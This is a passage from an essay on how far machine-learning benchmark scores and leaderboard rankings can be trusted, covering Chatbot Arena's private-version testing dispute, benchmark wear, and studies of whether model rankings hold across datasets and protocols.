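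The organiser of a common test chooses the data, the scoring rules and the computer, and may have an interest in the result. Three of the Open ASR Leaderboard paper's nine authors work for NVIDIA. The company has 18 of the 86 models on the leaderboard, more than any other, and the speed tests run on an NVIDIA processor. Nothing in the paper suggests that this affected the ranking. Others can check the results on the public datasets by rerunning the public scripts, but they can't check the results on the private datasets.

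Developers decide which systems to enter. When a reader asked in November 2025 why the leaderboard had no models from China, Hugging Face replied that the omission wasn't intentional and that the community contributes most of the models. A model missing from the leaderboard may therefore be better than the one ranked first. Companies also choose which tests to publicise. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) found 231 different benchmarks in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025.

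A more serious dispute about selective entry concerns Chatbot Arena, LMArena's website where people type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 17 points, for example, should win about 52% of their direct contests.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies could test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best one's score. Between January and March 2025 they counted 27 private versions from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from universities. To see how much this could help, they entered some models themselves:

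| Private entries | Scores | Models ranked between them |
|---|---|---|
| two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1052 and 1069 | 4 |
| two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B | 1059 and 1097 | 9 |

The gap between the identical copies can only be due to chance, and it is within the scores' margins of error of about 20 points either way. A company that published only the higher score would still have gained four places. The second gap probably also reflects a real difference in how much voters liked the two versions.

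LMArena disputes the conclusion in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It argues that the selection bias "vanishes rapidly" because new votes keep coming in, and promises to state explicitly that all companies may test several versions before release. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a rebuttal of a simulation in the study, reports negligible differences between the scores of identical submissions, even after 50 submissions.

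LMArena's argument holds for luck, since the score of a version that was merely lucky should fall as more people vote. But new votes don't cancel the advantage of choosing the version voters like best out of 27. LMArena doesn't consider this a fault, and The Decoder quotes its statement that if testing helps developers match people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". That is a fair answer for someone who wants a pleasant chatbot, but it doesn't help someone comparing two companies' methods, because a company that chose from 27 versions and one that entered a single version weren't tested under the same conditions.

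The study also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received about 30%. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its results on other tests improved little.

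Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the site. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that one of their models seemed to appear in fewer contests than its rivals. They want LMArena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. ADReSS similarly limited teams to five attempts, but teams under such a limit can still report only their best result unless every score is published.

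### Cost and wear

With a common test, an organiser reruns the systems so that authors don't have to. For speech recognition, this takes little computing time. The leaderboard's short English clips add up to about 170 hours of audio. At the speeds in the paper, Parakeet TDT v2 would transcribe them in about three minutes, and Mistral's Voxtral Small, the slowest open model in the table, in a little over three hours. Setting up dozens of systems that depend on different software takes far more work. Agent tests can be expensive even without this work. Running GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost $26,098.

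Common tests also become less useful over time. Developers learn what raises scores on them, and the best scores eventually come so close to the maximum that they no longer separate the systems. WMT avoids much of this by using new texts every year, but BLEU scores from different years then can't be compared.

Reusing a test for years may distort its results less than expected. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested existing models on new images, collected in much the same way as the original test images that researchers had used for years. On one version of the new test, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, a drop the study attributes mainly to slightly harder images rather than to years of tuning on the old ones. The models stayed in nearly the same order. On another version, with easier images, none of the best 13 models moved by more than one place.

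### Can rankings hold when scores don't?

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, draws on such results in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* to argue that model rankings often carry over from one dataset to another. He accepts that accuracy figures don't, even when the datasets are similar, but he argues that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks. If he is right, a reader could trust the order of the models in a paper's table without trusting their scores.

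In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested whether model rankings would hold on a dataset that they made as different from ImageNet as they could. It matches ImageNet's size, with 1,000 images in each of 1,000 categories, but the categories are unrelated. A program chose the images from the web by their captions, and no one checked the labels. The researchers trained nine well-known types of image-recognition model from scratch on this dataset, with the same budget for finding good settings. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine models came out in the same order. The relative improvement from one model to the next was also similar.

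Nine models in the same order are very unlikely to be a coincidence, but they span about a decade of progress, and large differences are more likely to persist on new data than the fractions of a point that separate many rival systems. Salaudeen and Hardt also cite earlier work in which the order did not fully carry over to some smaller and older datasets.

Comparing models on a common test requires treating them equally. Salaudeen and Hardt trained every model on the same data and tuned it to the same extent, but developers of language models choose their own training data and often don't disclose it. Some include material that resembles a particular test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) show in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that this distorts comparisons between models, though they don't consider it cheating, since the test items themselves stay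 out of the training data.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, measured how much the order of 61 language models depends on the choice of benchmark. They ranked the models on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after giving each model the same extra training for the benchmark in question. They measured the agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau:

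tau = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Tau is 1 if two benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 if they agree on only half of the pairs of models. The average between benchmarks was 0.52 for the models as released, which means that two benchmarks put about 76% of pairs in the same order. After the models received equal training, the average rose to 0.76, or about 88% of pairs. The average agreement between NQ-Open, a question-answering test, and the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

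Even with equal preparation, two benchmarks rank roughly one pair of models in eight differently. The method also ranks models by how well they can learn a task, whereas an ordinary benchmark ranks them by how well the released versions perform. It suits a company that plans to train a model further, but not someone who will use the model as released. It requires training data for each benchmark, and some commercial developers don't make it easy to train their models further. All 61 models were fairly small, with at most 14 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training).

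Later work has addressed some of these problems. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) presents a way to prepare models equally without separate training data, and reports a similar improvement in agreement. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats benchmarks as a game between developers. Under the usual rules, the game has no stable outcome, because some developer can always gain by changing how much it tunes its model to the test. If the organiser first gives every model the same preparation, then under mild assumptions the game has a single stable outcome, which ranks the models by their underlying quality. Real companies may not behave like the players in this game.

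### What stable rankings mean for copied scores

Hardt's evidence concerns rankings in which all the systems ran under the same protocol, so it doesn't cover tables that combine scores from several protocols. In a small example, Peng and colleagues reran three text-to-speech programs, had a speech recogniser transcribe the results, and compared the error rates with those in the original papers.

| System | English, original paper | English, rerun | Mandarin, original paper | Mandarin, rerun |
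|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | 1.24% | 0.92% | 0.77% | 0.87% |
| dots.tts | 1.34% | 1.11% | 0.96% | 1.04% |
| F5-TTS | 1.83% | 1.31% | 1.56% | 1.54% |

The scores changed by up to 0.52 points, but the order is the same in all four columns. Here readers of the original papers would have ranked the systems correctly, although the papers may have used different settings. But suppose that a team reran only dots.tts in English and copied the score of Qwen3-TTS from its paper. Dots.tts would then seem to lead by 1.11% to 1.24%, although it is behind in both English columns. (The order isn't entirely secure anyway. With another setting, Qwen3-TTS also scored 1.11% in the English rerun.)

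Some changes in test protocol alter how systems rank. LLaMA and Falcon swapped places when the evaluation harness changed, and two emotion-recognition systems swapped places when they were tested on new speakers.

Stable rankings therefore help most with comparisons inside a paper. If a team tested systems A and B the same way and A won clearly, A will probably also win on similar data elsewhere. Readers can sometimes link two such results. If one paper shows that A beats B and another shows that B beats C, A is probably better than C, even if no paper tested them together. But papers usually show that a new system beats an older one. If A and C both beat B, readers can't tell which of the two is better until somebody runs them on the same test.
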